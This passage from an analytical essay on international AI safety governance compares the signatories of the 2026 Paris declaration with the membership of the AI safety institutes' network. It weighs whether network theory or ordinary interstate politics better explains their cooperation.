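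Developers who signed committed to disclose their models' known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate" and build ways to shut down models they control, including during training. The signatories wanted faster alerts about serious incidents but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, and remained open to others. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies on both lists.

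The United States did not sign the declaration, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

The network's members split over the two texts:

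| Member of the AI institutes' network | On the September call's launch list | On the Dutch list for Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes (Commission) | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Only Canada is on both lists. Two years of technical cooperation had not led the members' governments to a common position on how to control advanced AI. The Paris Declaration is also not a treaty, so it is not evidence that the network helped to produce one. The complementarity thesis partly fits, because the network is doing some of the groundwork for a formal agreement, but no such agreement exists.

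### Networks or ordinary politics?

The best evidence for the network theory is that American officials contributed to the common guidance on testing, although their government did not join either declaration. Officials found useful work to do together even though their countries' leaders disagreed about controlling AI, and they continued it through a change of president in Washington and a change of name. Verdier's version of the theory also correctly predicts that members would not share findings when doing so could put them at a disadvantage.

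Ordinary politics between states could explain much of the record without network theory, including who launched the network, who could join it, when the American role shrank, and why Britain and Canada send sensitive reports through an intelligence alliance.

When leaders became alarmed in 2026, they dealt directly with each other. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada about a plan for AI regulation. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body. Støre said that the American president seemed to care only about beating China. Days after the Paris meeting, Britain issued a joint statement on AI with Norway, which has no seat in the institutes' network. The statement covers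 defence and computing power as well as security and governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The United States also has other forums. In November 2026 it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, with five working groups to coordinate the effort, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. This fits the power explanation, under which a large state cooperates on the subjects it cares about and picks the forum that suits it.

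Politics explains more than the network theory about the questions that matter most to governments, such as who takes part and whether companies face binding limits. The network theory better explains why technical work continued among governments that disagreed on those questions. But that work has required very little of the members. None had to restrain a national company or give up a secret, so it is weak evidence that the institutes could cooperate on anything harder.

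A joint test of an unreleased American model would be much stronger evidence, because the American centre would have to persuade the developer to allow it and trust its foreign colleagues with the findings. The evidence would be stronger still if institutes outside the Five Eyes took part and saw the full results. If the centre did this without instructions from the White House, the network would also come much closer to passing Risse-Kappen's test.
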